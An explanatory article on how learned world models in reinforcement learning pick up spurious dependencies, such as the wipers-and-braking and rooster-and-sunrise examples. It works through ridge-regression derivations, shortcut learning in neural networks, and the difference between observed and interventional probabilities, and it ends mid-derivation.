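# Spurious correlations in learned world models and how they hurt generalisation in reinforcement learning

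## What is a learned world model, and when is one of its dependencies spurious?

A world model learns to predict what happens next in an environment, given the current state and an action. Engineers use world models in reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as the program that controls a robot or a game character, learns from rewards which actions to take. A world model can predict its training data accurately and still rely on the wrong inputs. Its predictions then fail where those inputs no longer correlate with the outcome, and an agent that acts on the predictions makes mistakes.

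### States, actions, rewards and policies

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulate a car that has to reach a destination on a flat surface. In this example, the state is a list of numbers giving the car's direction, speed, velocity along the x-axis and y-axis, and position. The action at each step is a steering angle. A reward is a number that scores each step, for instance one point on arrival and nothing before. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "turn towards the destination".

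Researchers describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) gives the expected reward at that step. The discount factor is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

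### How engineers fit a world model and use it

A world model is an estimate of P, which the agent usually does not know. The training data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and the next state. Engineers feed the state and action into a neural network and adjust its weights until its output is close to the recorded next state, on average across all the recordings. To predict further ahead, they feed the predicted state back in with another action and repeat, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout.

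This procedure gives weight to any input that lowers the error on the recordings, whatever the reason that it does so.

An agent can use the finished model to plan, by trying out action sequences in it and choosing the one with the best predicted result. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a common planner called the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, rolls each one out in the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the best few, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The agent then takes the first action of the resulting plan and plans again from wherever it ends up. Planners of this kind also work on physical robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) took a network that had already learned from video, trained a world model on top of it with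 62 hours of robot recordings, and used that model to make a robot arm handle objects in an unfamiliar setting.

The other main use of a world model is to generate practice data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) fitted a world model to recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. The recordings total 2,500 hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since revised to cover their system. Hafner and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate the players and then improved it on rollouts from the model, without any contact with the game. Their agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) built a model of largely the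 same design for 200 simulated control tasks and used it in a planner that looks 32 steps ahead.

### Why a policy meets states that the data lack

The policy that produced the recordings, whether human or machine, is called the behaviour policy. It determined which actions the data contain and, through those actions, which states. Suppose the toy car's recorded driver always took wide, gentle turns. A learner looking for a faster route will try sharp turns, and after a few of them the car will be in positions and directions that no recording shows. Any policy that improves on the behaviour policy has to differ from it somewhere, so some mismatch with the recorded data is unavoidable.

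Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a small error in the model can have the same effect as a change of policy, and can lead the agent into wholly unexplored states. An agent that can still interact with its environment can record what happens in those states and retrain the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot do this because the data are fixed. The model then has evidence only about the states, actions and combinations of them that occur in the data, which together are called the data's support. Anything absent from the data or very rare in them is out of distribution.

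### The wiper story

Zhu and colleagues open their paper with a thought experiment about a car whose speed depends on the gas and brake pedals, not on the windscreen wipers. A world model trained on recordings from rainy days learns to predict deceleration whenever the wipers go on, because the two occur together in the rain. The model therefore cannot generalise to other weather. If a driver wipes dust off the windscreen on a dry road and keeps her speed, the model still predicts that she slows down.

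The example assumes that it rains on and off during the recordings. If the wipers ran constantly, the wiper input would never change and could not correlate with the car's speed. Presumably, when a shower starts, the driver switches on the wipers and brakes gently, and the car slows.

Rain is the confounder here because it causes both variables, making them move together though neither affects the other. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines two variables as confounded if a third causes both, and calls the resulting correlation spurious if neither directly causes the other. Confounders often go unrecorded, as the rain would if the car had no rain sensor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that most machine-learning papers use "confounder" in some other sense.

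A trained model has a spurious dependence when it relies on an input that correlates with the outcome in the training data but does not cause it. The correlation in the data is called a spurious correlation, and a model can be trained on data with many of these without relying on any of them.

A spurious correlation can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide without causing it. That prediction is safe as long as the moon's orbit doesn't change. The link between wipers and braking is much easier to break, because any driver can switch the wipers on or off without braking.

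Bell and Wang also found that very few of the 65 machine-learning papers they sampled used the causal definition. In the others, whether a correlation counted as spurious depended on whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, was one a person would use, or did harm. Two papers that report "spurious correlations" may therefore have measured different things.

### Reading a causal graph

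A causal graph is a drawing in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. The wiper story has these arrows:

- rain → wipers
- rain → brake → next speed
- gas → next speed
- current speed → next speed

The wipers and the speed are correlated because rain affects both, a pattern known as a fork, but no arrow in the graph leads from the wipers to the speed. Rain is not a parent of the next speed either. In this simplified story, rain slows the car only by making the driver brake, so a model that has the brake pressure needs neither the rain nor the wipers to predict the next speed.

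The graph gives a precise meaning to "produce" in the definition of spurious dependence. An intervention sets a variable regardless of what would normally determine it. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as replacing the rule for that variable and leaving the other rules unchanged. On the graph, this erases the arrows into the variable. Without the arrow from rain to wipers, nothing connects the wipers to the car's speed. P(car slows | wipers on) is high in the rainy recordings, but P(car slows | do(wipers on)) is no higher than with the wipers off. An agent that chooses its own actions needs the "do" probability, which can't always be determined from recordings, especially when they leave out the causes of the recorded actions.

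### Dense and causal models

Most world models make no use of such a graph. In a dense model, every predicted variable may depend on every input. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a room that has two doors, A and B, and a clock on the wall. A dense model predicts the next angle of door A from the robot's action, the angles of both doors and the time on the clock. A causal model predicts each variable only from the inputs that affect it in the environment, which for door A are its own current angle and the action. If the state has n variables s₁, …, sₙ, the dense model estimates

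P(next sⱼ | s₁, …, sₙ, a)

for every j, and the causal model estimates

P(next sⱼ | parents of next sⱼ).

The difference grows quickly with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated tabletop with 23 state variables and one action. This gives 23 × 24 = 552 possible dependencies, and a dense model allows all of them.

Engineers sometimes block a dependency by design. Dreamer 4 contains units that hold the current task, which the policy uses. Hafner and colleagues blocked the flow of information from these units to the parts that predict the future, so that actions could directly influence the predictions but the task could not. They call this step crucial for avoiding "causal confusion". The risk arises because people who want wood walk up to trees, so a model could predict a good deal about the next frame of recorded play from the task alone.

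Whether an input is spurious depends on the data as well as on the graph. In the toy car, the next y-position equals the current y-position plus the velocity along the y-axis, and the velocity along the x-axis does not affect it. But if the behaviour policy kept the car at one constant speed v, then v_x² + v_y² = v² in every recording, and the size of either component determines the size of the other. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the x-velocity then becomes a spurious variable for the y-position, even though there is no hidden variable. Recording the car at many different speeds removes this spurious dependency.

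### Irrelevant inputs and unfamiliar states

The literature often uses the same name for the wiper fault and a related one, in which a network's prediction changes with an irrelevant input. Such an input neither affects the outcome nor predicts it in training. Suppose the car's recordings include the frequency of the radio. Drivers change stations at random, so the frequency carries no information about speed. Training should reduce its weight to zero, but training is approximate and only tests the values that occur. If a weight of 0.01 remains on an input that always lay between −1 and 1 in training, the input shifts the prediction by at most 0.01, which is too little to notice. An input of 100 would shift it by 1.

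Wang and colleagues tested for this kind of disturbance and described it as sensitivity to spurious correlations. In one of their simulated environments, ten objects change colour according to a causal graph, while their positions are redrawn at random at each step. In another, three markers that the robot cannot touch drift randomly across a table. The test moves the objects or markers to positions that never occurred in training and scores the predictions for everything else. Dense models did much worse under this test. However, the positions and markers had never predicted anything, so the result is evidence about irrelevant inputs and does not show that a model was misled by a predictive one like the wipers.

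Tomar and colleagues also conflate irrelevant inputs with spurious dependencies. Their appendix lists both irrelevant information and hidden confounders as sources of spurious correlation. In their test, they predicted the position of a simulated humanoid's left knee with and without readings from its left shoulder and elbow, and the prediction was better without them. They describe those readings as "seemingly uncorrelated" with the knee. If that is right, the test showed the effect of irrelevant inputs. But people swing their arms when they walk, and a simulated body may do something similar, in which case some of the effect could come from spurious dependence.

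The word "irrelevant" can also mislead, because a part of the state that is irrelevant to the task can still be correlated in training with a part that matters. Ding and colleagues call this a "distraction correlation". A model that relies on the irrelevant part has a spurious dependence in the same sense as in the wiper example.

The distinction matters in practice because more data of the same kind helps with only one of the two faults. More recordings give the training procedure more evidence that the radio frequency is worthless, but more rainy days only confirm that wipers and deceleration go together. Chance correlations in a small sample fall in between. Statisticians count coincidence as a source of spurious correlation (Bell and Wang; *The Clever Hans Mirage*, 2024), but a coincidence fades as the sample grows.

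A model can also be wrong even when it uses the right inputs. If no recorded driver ever braked hard at 150 kilometres an hour, the model has to extrapolate how fast the car slows, and its prediction may be poor even if it uses only the pedals and the current speed. A causal model has this problem too. Hansen and Wang attribute most of their model's failures to such gaps in the data. In one example, from the video game Pong, the model predicts that the ball jumps back into play after a player scores. They found that such errors were most frequent in states with little data.

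In principle, holding the true causes at familiar values and changing only the suspect input distinguishes plain inaccuracy from the other two faults. If the prediction changes, the model is relying on something it should ignore. In practice the faults overlap, because the rainy recordings lack the combination of wipers on and brake untouched, even though they contain many examples of each separately. A dense model needs examples of that combination to predict the speed correctly, but a causal model doesn't, because the wipers are not among its inputs for speed.

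## Why does narrow training data lead a model to rely on the wrong inputs?

The number of such examples a dense model needs depends on what else influences its weights. If two inputs nearly always change together, the recordings contain little evidence about which of them produces the outcome, and many different sets of weights fit almost equally well. Training still ends with one set, so something other than cause and effect determines which one. With only two weights, the process can be worked out by hand.

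### The wiper example in numbers

Let b be 1 when the driver brakes and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 when the wipers run and 0 otherwise. Braking changes the car's speed by −4 m/s² and the wipers change it by 0. With both off, the car keeps its speed. A linear world model predicts the change as

β_b·b + β_w·w,

and the correct weights are β_b = −4 and β_w = 0. In the recordings, the brake and the wipers are each on half the time.

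Suppose first that the two inputs always agree. The model then only has to predict −4 when both are on and 0 when both are off, so any two weights that sum to −4 fit perfectly, such as −4 and 0, 0 and −4, or 6 and −10. More recordings of the same kind don't narrow down the weights.

Engineers often add a penalty k(β_b² + β_w²) to the average squared error, a method known as ridge regression. The penalty favours small weights and makes the solution unique. The squares of −4 and 0 sum to 16, while those of −2 and −2 sum to 8, so a small penalty leads to weights of about −2 and −2. The model then predicts that a car slows down at about 2 m/s² both when the driver only wipes dust off the windscreen and when the driver brakes with the wipers off, although the correct figures are 0 and 4 m/s² respectively.

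Now suppose the brake and wipers differ in 1% of the records, half with only the brake on and half with only the wipers on, and set k = 0.005. The correct weights fit perfectly but incur a penalty of 0.005 × 16 = 0.08. Weights of −2 and −2 halve the penalty, but their predictions are off by 2 m/s² in the 1% of records where the two inputs differ, which adds 0.04 for a total of 0.08. With weights of −3 and −1, the predictions are off by only 1 m/s² in those records, which adds 0.01 to a penalty of 0.05 for a lower total of 0.06. The exact optimum is −2.99 for the brake and −0.99 for the wipers.

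The wipers' weight falls quickly as disagreements become more common:

| Records in which brake and wipers agree | Brake weight | Wiper weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| 99.9% | −2.17 | −1.81 |
| 99% | −2.99 | −0.99 |
| 90% | −3.81 | −0.17 |
| 75% | −3.91 | −0.07 |

Testing the model on more rainy days would hardly reveal the problem. When the wipers and the brake agree 99% of the time, the model's average squared error is about 0.01. If drivers used them independently, the error would be about 0.5.

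Without the penalty, the 1% of records in which the inputs disagree are enough to identify the correct weights, given enough data. If the measurements have random noise of 1 m/s², the estimated wiper weight scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 10/√n for n records, which is 0.1 for 10,000 records and 0.01 for a million. More rainy days are therefore useless only if the inputs always agree, or if the penalty stays equally strong relative to the average error as the data grow.

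### The general linear case

Zhu and colleagues analyse the same problem for any linear model. Take one causal input x_c and one spurious input x_s. The outcome is y = β\*x_c + ε_c, where ε_c is noise. In the full range of situations the two inputs are independent, but in the training data

x_s = γx_c + ε_s,

where ε_s has mean zero and a small variance σ_s².

Their first lemma states that the training loss is the same for every choice of λ if the model puts weight β\* − λγ on the cause and weight λ on the spurious input. Substituting the equation for x_s gives the prediction

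(β\* − λγ)x_c + λx_s = β\*x_c + λε_s.

The proof drops the last term. Because ε_s has mean zero, the term doesn't affect the average prediction, but it still adds λ²σ_s² to the squared error (if the two noise terms are uncorrelated). The lemma is therefore exact only when σ_s² = 0, meaning that the spurious input is an exact function of the causal one, as when the wipers always match the brake. In every other case, the causal solution is the only best solution to the unpenalised problem. The lemma still holds approximately when σ_s² is small, because a wrong λ then adds very little to the squared error.

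The second lemma adds the ridge penalty and solves for λ. Writing σ_c² for the variance of the causal input, the appendix derives

λ = β\*γσ_c²k / (σ_c²σ_s² + σ_c²γ²k + σ_c²k + σ_s²k + k²).

This reproduces the wiper result. With 99% agreement, β\* = −4, γ = 0.99, σ_c² = 0.5, σ_s² = 0.00995 and k = 0.005, which gives λ = −0.99. (The two variances are mean squares here, because the wiper model has no constant term.)

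Zhu and colleagues then set k = σ_s²/β\*², citing a formula by the statisticians Hoerl and Kennard, and obtain

λ = β\*γ / (β\*² + γ² + 1 + (σ_s²/σ_c²)(1 + 1/β\*²)).

The paper misprints the ratio in this formula as σ_s²/σ_s², both in the main text and in the statement of the lemma in the appendix. That ratio is always 1, so λ would not depend on how closely the two inputs are related. The derivation in the appendix ends with σ_s²/σ_c², and only this version supports the paper's conclusion that a closer relation makes λ larger.

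Since β\*² + γ² is at least 2|β\*γ|, the formula implies that λ always lies between −½ and ½. This limit comes from the choice of k, which shrinks with σ_s². In the wiper example, the rule gives a penalty of about 0.0006 and a wiper weight of −0.22. The fixed penalty of 0.005 gave a weight of −0.99, well outside the limit.

The last step is a bound on the prediction error. The model's prediction differs from the causal prediction by λ(x_s − γx_c). If no input exceeds X_max in size, this difference is at most X_max|λ|(|γ| + 1). The causal prediction itself misses the outcome by the noise, which is at most ε_max. Adding the two gives

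expected error ≤ X_max|λ|(|γ| + 1) + ε_max.

Each further spurious input adds another term of the first kind. For the wipers, the bound is 0.99 × 1.99 = 1.97 m/s², while the largest actual error is about 1 m/s². A higher upper bound weakens the guarantee but does not prove that the error is higher. The analysis also assumes that the true causal graph is known. Zhu and colleagues then derive a similar bound for the estimated value of a policy.

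### Why removing the penalty is not enough

Leaving out the penalty often fails to avoid the problem, and Bombari and Mondelli (2025) give two reasons why in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They study inputs made of a core feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature correlated with it, such as a photograph of a boat on blue water. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the water, and check whether the output still correlates with the original label.

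In linear regression without a penalty, the reliance was zero on average. But some penalty usually improves predictions on new data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, given enough data, the best penalty lies in a range where the reliance is positive and still rising. An engineer who tunes the penalty on held-out recordings therefore selects a model with some spurious dependence. The wiper example shows the same effect. With 200 noisy records, including one of each kind of disagreement, the penalty that gives the best predictions for further rainy days is about 0.0006, and it gives the wipers an average weight of −0.22. This penalty reduces the scatter due to noise, and the resulting bias adds little error as long as the wipers and the brake keep agreeing.

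The other reason applies to neural networks that have more weights than training examples. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network of this kind and found substantial reliance on the spurious feature even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training only changes the last layer. Many weights fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent, the standard training method, picks the smallest of them if it starts from zero. The authors proved that such a network behaves like linear regression with an additional penalty of

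2d·μ̃² / (n·μ₁²),

where d is the number of dimensions of each feature, n is the number of examples, and μ̃²/μ₁² measures how far the network's activation function departs from a straight line. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, a common activation function (tanh) produced a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature. A nearly linear function produced a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

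### Why neural networks favour easy features

Gradient descent also learns some patterns faster than others. In the simplest theory, the error along a given direction in the data shrinks as e^(−ηst), where t is the training time, η is the learning rate, and s measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. In the wiper example with 99% agreement, s is 0.995 for the direction in which the brake and the wipers change together and 0.005 for their difference. The sum of the two weights is therefore learned 199 times faster than the difference between them. If both weights start at zero and there is no penalty, they reach −2.03 for the brake and −1.93 for the wipers by the time their sum has covered 99% of the distance to −4. More than 99% of the initial loss is gone by then, so an engineer could easily stop training.

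*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies this theory to linear networks trained on data in which most examples share a shortcut. In one of the paper's datasets, 95% of the waterbirds are pictured in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The paper proves that features shared by most examples have a larger s, so the network learns them sooner. These features also keep more influence after training, provided that the examples within each group vary. In experiments with larger, nonlinear networks, the shortcuts predicted the label less accurately than the core features but aligned better with the directions the network learns fastest.

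*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also found, in work on images, that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance in the raw data. In a set of coloured digits where colour matched the label in 90% of cases, colour accounted for about a quarter of all the variance between images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learned from a few coarse image patterns even though a larger number of fine patterns predicted the label better. The paper attributes this to gradient starvation, in which an easy feature removes most of the error and leaves little from which the network can learn a harder one.

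Networks can prefer one input so strongly that they ignore another that predicts the label equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one image. The digit was a 0 whenever the photograph showed a car and a 1 whenever it showed a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Using larger networks, adding penalties or averaging over several networks did not reduce this reliance. The method in the 2026 paper got networks to use the photograph as well, by treating the dominant components of the network as its most important features.

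Researchers disagree about where the preference for shortcuts comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which deeper nonlinear networks had a stronger bias towards shortcuts, while linear models had none. It also cites evidence that untrained networks already favour simple functions because of their activation functions. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, derive a bias in linear networks that arises because most training examples share the shortcut. These may be separate causes whose effects add up.

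### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a network needs before it abandons a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a model is

L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut has a small L and a causal rule has a smaller D. The causal rule becomes cheaper overall once N exceeds

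(L_causal − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_causal).

Suppose the causal rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example in encoding the data. The learner then switches to the causal rule at 100,000 examples. If exceptions to the shortcut are so rare that the saving is only 0.01 bits per example, it switches at a million. If the shortcut never fails in the data, the causal rule saves nothing and the learner never switches.

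To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell small digits from large ones. Each digit's shape determined its label, and its colour was correlated with the label. After training on datasets of different sizes, they shuffled one feature at a time and measured the loss in accuracy. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually rather than all at once.

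Very large datasets caused a different problem, which was that networks relied less on the shape of the digit. Some images also carried a watermark that revealed their source, and the relation between colour and label differed between sources. Networks could use the watermark and colour together to predict the label, but this required memorising many watermarks, so they did it only when the dataset was very large. A driving model could similarly learn to recognise individual drivers and predict from their habits, which would fail with a new driver.

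These experiments all used image classifiers. There is less evidence on world models, but some of it shows a similar effect. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) trained a world model on recordings of an expert in a simple navigation task. With 150 recorded trajectories, the model predicted the expert's usual next move almost regardless of the action it was given. With 300,000 trajectories from the same source, it responded almost perfectly to the action.

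Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested which source a world model uses when it can obtain the same variable in two ways. The model could read the variable from a single frame or infer it from how the simulated system responded to actions over time. Vakalis expected the model to use the source whose removal would raise the training loss more. Instead, it always used the single frame, even when removing the responses would have raised the loss more. The model could learn from the responses, since it did so when the variable could not be read from a frame. Neither source was spurious in this experiment, and Vakalis does not claim to know why the model used the single frame. But the result shows that the training loss alone does not determine which of two redundant inputs a world model uses.

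Chance also plays a part. Near the threshold where the model began to pick up the variable from the responses, Vakalis repeated the same training 20 times with different random starting points. The variable became readable from the responses in nine of the runs. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues (2022) found that models with equal training performance often behave differently in use, across many areas of machine learning, and called this underspecification.

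### Where the coincidences come from

Inputs can come to move together in the recordings in several ways.

Training data can be narrow because the policy that collected them was repetitive, as with the toy car that always drove at one speed. *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025, journal version) attributes spurious relations to the preferences of the policy that collected the data. The problem is worst when the policy always chooses the same action in the same state, because the data then cannot separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear systems with Gaussian noise. If the policy adds a little random variation to its actions, with variance σ², the data do determine the effect of the action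 in principle. But a model with an error of δ on the recorded data can still have an error of δ/σ² on actions that vary with variance 1, which is 100 times larger when σ = 0.1.

An agent that learns by acting can create spurious correlations in its own training data. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this "policy confounding". If an agent always follows the same path, it can learn to rely on any observation that indicates how far along the path it is, and this fails when it starts from somewhere else. The paper is about policies, but a world model trained on the agent's recordings would learn from the same narrow set of paths.

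Data from several agents can also be too narrow if the agents always behave the same way. If two robots always give way to each other at a door, a model may learn this behaviour as if it were a law of physics. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, found that world models learned the physics of multi-agent tasks more accurately when the recorded agents' policies varied more.

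Rain is the confounder in the wiper example because it leads drivers both to use the wipers and to brake. A more varied set of drivers would help only if some of them used the wipers in dry weather or drove through rain without braking. *BECAUSE*, a method for offline reinforcement learning, is based on the premise that confounders in the data are the main reason accurate world models can still produce poor policies.

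**Selective recording.** The way people collect or filter data can create a correlation between inputs that have no common cause. Suppose drivers use the brake and the wipers independently, each half of the time, but a company deletes every record in which both are off, in order to save storage. Of the remaining records, a third have only the brake on, a third have only the wipers on and a third have both on. Brake and wipers now have a correlation of −0.5, and the brake is always on when the wipers are off.

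The conditions during recording can have the same effect. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned from demonstrations to pull a book off a shelf, sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. The researchers deliberately recorded most of the sideways pulls against a white background. They tested the robot with slightly different arrangements of books against the same background, and traced its failures to the demonstrations that paired the sideways pull with white. The robot was trained with a policy rather than a world model, but a world model trained on the same recordings would have the same coincidence in its data.

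## How can a model predict well yet be wrong about what actions do?

A world model can rely on a coincidence of this kind and still predict accurately while the coincidence lasts, but an agent's own actions can end it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a rooster whose crowing predicts sunrise and who never crows on a rainy day. A model that predicts the sun from the crowing is right about everything that happens, so they call it a "zero-error world-model". An agent that plans with this model and wants a sunny day will force the rooster to crow, which won't change the weather.

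The model has zero error only while the rooster crows on its own. An agent that forces the rooster to crow at midnight or in the rain creates situations that are not in the recordings, and the model's predictions for them are wrong.

### What recordings give and what a planner needs

Let h be the history, meaning everything the model receives about the past and present, and let a be the next action. A model trained on recordings estimates p(s′ | h, a), how often the next state was s′ after history h when the behaviour policy chose a. A planner needs p(s′ | h, do(a)), how often s′ would follow if someone set the action to a at every moment with history h. The two can differ because the behaviour policy may have chosen a at moments that were unusual in ways h does not show.

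*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind agent should press A, because A works 60% of the time and B works 40%.

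Suppose the agent learns from 1,000 recorded presses by someone who sees the colours. This person nearly always presses A when the light is red, but presses A out of habit half the time when it is green:

| Light | Presses of A | Door opened | Presses of B | Door opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 570 | 570 | 30 | 0 |
| Green | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 570 (74%) | 230 | 200 (87%) |

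If the recordings omit the light, a model fitted to them correctly predicts that the door opens after 87% of this person's presses of B and 74% of her presses of A. A colour-blind agent that plans with this model presses B and gets through the door 40% of the time. The model is accurate about her presses, but the door opened more often after B because she mostly pressed B when the light was green.

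If the recordings include the light, the agent can correct for it with the formula

p(open | do(button)) = Σ p(light) · p(open | light, button),

where the sum runs over the two colours. For A this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60%. The formula works for any demonstrator who sometimes presses each button under each colour.

### How a model comes to ignore the action

A model can also be wrong about actions when nothing is hidden. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, start from the distribution of next states that the behaviour policy π produces in a state s:

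p_π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions. This is an average over the policy's habits, and it does not depend on which action the agent takes next. If π nearly always takes the same action in s, the average is almost the same as the outcome of that action. A model that predicts the average then fits the recordings nearly as well as a correct model does, even though it ignores its action input.

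Suppose drivers who approach a red light brake 99% of the time. Braking produces an acceleration of −4 m/s², and not braking produces none. A model that ignores the brake predicts −3.96 m/s² at every red light, and its average squared error is only 0.99 × 0.04² + 0.01 × 3.96² = 0.16. If drivers braked half the time, the best such model would have an error of 4, which is 25 times as large. But when a planner uses the model to predict what happens if the car does not brake at a red light, the model still predicts −3.96 m/s² instead of 0. It has learned a spurious dependence on the light, which slows the car only by making the driver brake.

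Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, derives the cost of ignoring the action for any distribution of outcomes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the number of extra bits needed to encode the true outcomes with the model's probabilities. For a predictor g that ignores the action, the expected error is

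I(action; outcome | history) + KL(average outcome ‖ g).

The first term is the information the action carries about the outcome, and every predictor that ignores the action incurs it. The second term is zero if g predicts the average outcome over the actions used to test the model.

In the red-light example, the action determines the outcome, so the first term equals the uncertainty about the action. This is 0.08 bits on the drivers' recordings, but rises to 1 bit if a planner tries braking and not braking equally often. The second term then adds 2.3 bits, because the model still predicts the average over the drivers' habits. The model's error is therefore 0.08 bits on held-out recordings and 3.3 bits on the actions the planner tries.

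Some training methods make it easier for a model to ignore the action. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the model predicts an encoded version of the future. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that, in one common form of this training, the encoder that produces the target sees a trajectory that already contains the action's effect. The predictor can then match the target without using its action input.

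Varied actions or a great deal of data can fix this fault, because the 1% of drivers who did not brake provide examples of what happens without braking. More expert recordings fixed it in the navigation task described earlier. More data would not help with the door recordings, because a million more presses by the same person would still give the misleading 87%.

### Different environments, identical data

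Yu uses two small constructions to prove that some questions about actions cannot be answered from the recordings. Each construction is a pair of environments in which the action and the outcome can each be 0 or 1.

In the first pair of environments, the behaviour policy always takes action 0, and the outcome is always 0. Action 1 would also lead to outcome 0 in one environment, but would lead to outcome 1 in the other. Both environments produce the same recordings because the policy never takes action 1.

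In the second pair of environments, the demonstrator takes both actions. The demonstrator sees a fair coin come up 0 or 1 and takes the action with the same number. The recordings leave out the coin. In one environment the outcome equals the action, and in the other it equals the coin. Since the action always matches the coin, in both environments half the recordings show action 0 followed by outcome 0, and the other half show action 1 followed by outcome 1.

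| Environment | Recordings (action, outcome) | Chance of outcome 1 if someone sets the action to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 never tried, outcome always 0 | all (0, 0) | 0 |
| Action 1 never tried, outcome equals action | all (0, 0) | 1 |
| Hidden coin, outcome equals action | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | 1 |
| Hidden coin, outcome equals coin | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | ½ |

The rooster example fits the second construction if the coin represents whether dawn is near, the action is crowing and the outcome is sunrise. In the real world, sunrise depends on whether dawn is near, not on crowing. But a world in which crowing made the sun rise would produce the same recordings.

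A larger network or a longer recording cannot help in either case, because a learner that receives the same data from both environments must give the same answer for both. That answer may be correct if the learner's design happens to favour the true environment, but the data do not support it over the alternative.

Yu also calculates how much reward a learner can lose through this ignorance. Suppose action 0 always gives a reward of ½ and is the only action in the recordings, while action 1 gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Compared with always taking the best action, a learner that picks action 1 with probability q loses an average of (1 − q)/2 in the first environment and q/2 in the second. The larger of these losses is at least ¼ for any q. A learner that copies the demonstrator has q = 0 and can lose ½. If the learner can try action 1 once, it finds out which environment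 it is in and can avoid any further loss.

Yu designed these examples for a debate about world-action models, which predict a future first and then infer the action that goes with it. If such a model learns the demonstrations perfectly, it takes action a with probability

Σ p(y | h) · p(a | h, y) = p(a | h),

where the sum runs over the possible futures y. This is the demonstrator's own rate of choosing a, so predicting the future has not led to better choices. The same two factors also yield a forward model, since p(y | h, a) = p(y | h) · p(a | h, y) / p(a | h). A planner could use that to compare actions, but it is still the probability from the recordings and misleads in the same cases.

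### When the two probabilities are equal

Let Y(a) be the outcome that would follow at a given moment if the action were a. The probability from the recordings equals the one a planner needs under three conditions:

- **Consistency:** whenever the recorded action is a, the recorded outcome is Y(a).
- **No unrecorded influence:** among moments with the same history h, the choice of action carries no information about Y(a). Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.
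- **Coverage:** the behaviour policy sometimes takes action a when the history is h, so p(a | h) > 0. Statisticians call this positivity.

The proof takes three steps:

p(y | h, do(a)) = P(Y(a) = y | h)
= P(Y(a) = y | h, action = a)
= p(y | h, a).

The first line defines an intervention, the second assumes there are no unrecorded influences, and the third assumes consistency. Coverage ensures that the last two expressions are defined.

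The proof in Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), *WhatIf*, makes the role of a hidden variable clearer. Let z be anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the history. Then

p(s′ | h, a) = Σ p(s′ | h, z, a) · p(z | h, a),

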